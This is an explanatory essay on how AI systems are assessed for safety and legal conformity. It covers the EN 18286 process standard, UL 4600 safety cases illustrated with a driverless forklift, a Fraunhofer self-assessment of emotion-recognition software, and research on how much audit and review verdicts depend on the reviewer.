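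A good auditor would ask how the company arrived at 60%, and could object if the risk analysis did not support it. But the standard contains no figure to compare it with. The legal duty to be accurate still applies, and the draft's annex does not list Article 15, so following EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity on accuracy. An authority could therefore challenge the program, but it would have only the word "appropriate" to rely on. Process audits can also wrongly fail a small firm that has an excellent program but untidy records.

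When CEN-CENELEC announced the finished standard, it wrote that the standard "changes everything". That claim is understandable for companies that had no legally recognised way to organise their work. A rejected applicant gains much less, because the provider still chooses the limit that matters to the applicant.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

The American safety organisation UL, founded in 1894, is best known for testing products against detailed requirements. In August 2021, it told NIST, which had requested comments on managing the risks of AI, that for autonomous products the "usual prescriptive approach for product safety is not practical" (UL, 2021). UL warned that training data, sensor feedback and other inputs can alter an AI system's behaviour, and that a system may be more malleable than its designers realise.

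UL proposed the safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its standard for safety cases, UL 4600, first appeared in 2020 and covers self-driving cars and other products that work without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the current text also covers trucks. UL had a commercial interest in recommending the standard because it offered training in it.

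A safety case has three parts. The claims are statements that must be true, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claims, and why the product is safe enough if all the claims are true. In a large case, developers divide each claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence.

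UL 4600 specifies which topics the case must address. According to Underwriters Laboratories, the non-profit organisation that published it, the standard doesn't define pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk. It gives developers long lists of prompts about hazards and known pitfalls, which range from mandatory to recommended. The scope clause, reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a team that has answered every prompt might still not have one.

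The standard also requires an independent and knowledgeable person to review the case, but "independent" has a weaker meaning here than in most conformity assessment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee of the company. An accreditation body would call this a first-party assessment. An employee may know the product better than any outsider and may have had no part in designing it, but still depends on the developer for a salary.

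### One claim and the measurement that would refute it

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to link the argument to the product's later performance. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim or assumption. If the measurement crosses its limit, something in the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. The table uses invented figures to sketch one claim for a driverless version of the forklift truck.

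| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When somebody is in the truck's path, the camera system detects them while the truck can still stop |
| Argument | At its top speed of 2 m/s, the truck travels 1 m before the brakes act and 2 m while braking, so it needs 3 m. The camera system detects people 5 m away |
| Evidence | Brake tests with a full load, video tests with people at 5 m, and tests of the speed limiter |
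| Assumptions | The floor is dry, the light is at least 50 lux, and nobody steps out less than 3 m ahead |
| Indicator | How often a separate laser scanner finds a person within 3 m whom the camera system has not yet reported |
| Limit | The developer claims at most one such event in 10,000 encounters. Four or more in the first 10,000 refute the claim |

If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, four or more events would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The laser scanner matters because a camera system can't count the people it misses. The indicator would also reveal problems unrelated to the network, such as a blind corner where workers step out from behind a shelf.

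If the developer installs a new network, it has to repeat the video tests, but the brake tests remain valid. Suppose instead that the warehouse raises the truck's top speed to 3 m/s. The truck then travels 1.5 m before braking and 4.5 m while braking, so it needs 6 m to stop, and detection at 5 m is no longer enough. The detector's test score is the same as before, so an assessor can discover that the truck has become unsafe only by checking the argument.

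Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, describes it as "goal-based, not process-based", according to the software company Ansys. This is its main advantage over a management system audit, because even a company with perfect procedures would have to show that its truck can stop in time. Engineers still use the method. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), for example, combines UL 4600 with a newer standard for automated driving.

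UL suggested extending the approach with a "privacy case" or a "fairness case". In a fairness case for the hiring program, the provider could claim that the program ranks equally qualified men and women alike. It could support the claim with tests on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. The provider could also submit such pairs every month alongside real applications, and the indicator might be the gap in ranking between the two CVs in each pair.

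### A self-assessment with the Fraunhofer catalogue

The AI assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer is a long questionnaire that combines questions about documents with technical evidence. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect evidence on each criterion and use it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

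Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied it to software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was part of an art installation that uses a webcam to change the plot of a film according to the visitor's expression. Nobody was developing the original program any more, so the researchers rebuilt it, looked for faults and made an improved version. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness, although other dimensions also carried a medium risk.

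The rebuilt program chose the right one of four emotions in about 54% of cases. Running it revealed that its average confidence was about 27%, hardly more than the 25% of a program that gives all four emotions the same probability. The earlier documentation had not shown this. The training data also contained no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have checked the program for fairness.

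The researchers added images, used other software to estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in them, and trained a much larger network. The table shows the new version's results.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19%, against a minimum of 60% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Difference between women and men | 3.56 percentage points |
| Largest difference between ethnic groups | 7.85 percentage points |
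| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. The improvement is probably real, although the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. But the verdict depended heavily on the researchers' own choices. They didn't derive the 60% minimum from any estimate of harm, and they applied it to the average, so poor results for older people did not count as a failure. They explained that they had found no more images of people over 70 and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that the developer would have to solve the problem before certification for other uses.

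The assessors also treated the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. The result is less reassuring under the calibration check that Buscemi and colleagues list. The new version's confidence is about ten percentage points above its accuracy, while the old version's was about 27 below. Another assessor using the same catalogue and figures could reasonably have failed the new version on this point.

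The assessment did not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and Fraunhofer completed it before the AI Act was final. Applying the catalogue is not one of the Act's assessment procedures, so it can't lead to a declaration of conformity. The provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation and post-market monitoring. It would also have to check that the system's use is legal, since the Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education. Self-assessment would not have been enough, because emotion recognition still requires a notified body.

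The exercise was still worthwhile because it led the developers to find and fix faults, and writing the documentation during development took little extra work. It also shows the risk of assessing documents alone, since the problem with the program's confidence appeared only when somebody ran the program.

### How much depends on the reviewer

The main objection to process audits and safety cases is that the verdict depends on who reads the argument, which is the problem that objective requirements were meant to solve.

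Research on auditors supports the concern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. These audits covered working conditions, but they used the same mix of records, interviews and observation as an audit under EN 18286.

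Few studies have directly measured how often reviewers disagree about safety cases. The closest evidence may come from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which had two separate committees judge the same 882 papers in 2021. They disagreed about 23% of the papers, and about half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement about roughly 35%. Like safety reviewers, the committees were experts judging written arguments about AI, but a conference has to choose the best papers from many good ones, whereas a safety reviewer can reject every inadequate case.

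Reviewers may also share the developer's wish to find the product safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

A well-known example of her concern is the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that the independent adviser had been lax. One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, and Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but rename them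 "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

Some researchers have tried to make assessments comparable again by calculating a numerical level of confidence in the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined such methods in 2017, found that they could produce implausible results, and advised against relying on them without further validation. For now, such a score may only obscure the reviewer's judgement.

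Supporters of safety cases reply, with good reason, that a score without an argument shows only that the system passed a test. The forklift detector could keep its score while the truck became too fast to stop in time, or pass while missing every crouching worker. Somebody always has to judge whether a test represents real use. With a fixed performance requirement, a committee makes that judgement once for every product and usually records little of its reasoning. In a safety case, the developer has to write the reasoning down, so critics can challenge it.

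But the reply doesn't justify abandoning measurable requirements, because an argument is easier to check when its parts are measurable. Two reviewers may disagree about whether the driverless forklift is safe enough, but they should agree on whether it stops within 3 m and how many late detections the scanner recorded. A standard for driverless forklifts could require these figures in every safety case, so buyers could compare them even where the arguments differ. Reviewers would then disagree about narrower questions, such as whether people ever step out from behind the shelves.

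The choice of reviewer needs rules as well. The findings on factory audits suggest that the developer shouldn't pay the reviewer directly, and that reviewers should change from time to time. A second reviewer assigned to refute the case would address Leveson's objection, and publishing the reviewers' disagreements would show buyers how uncertain the verdict is. This would be expensive, and for the most advanced AI it may not be enough. Developers who argue that a model is below a capability threshold often rely on confidential evidence, which can be ambiguous even to reviewers with access to it, as METR found at Anthropic.
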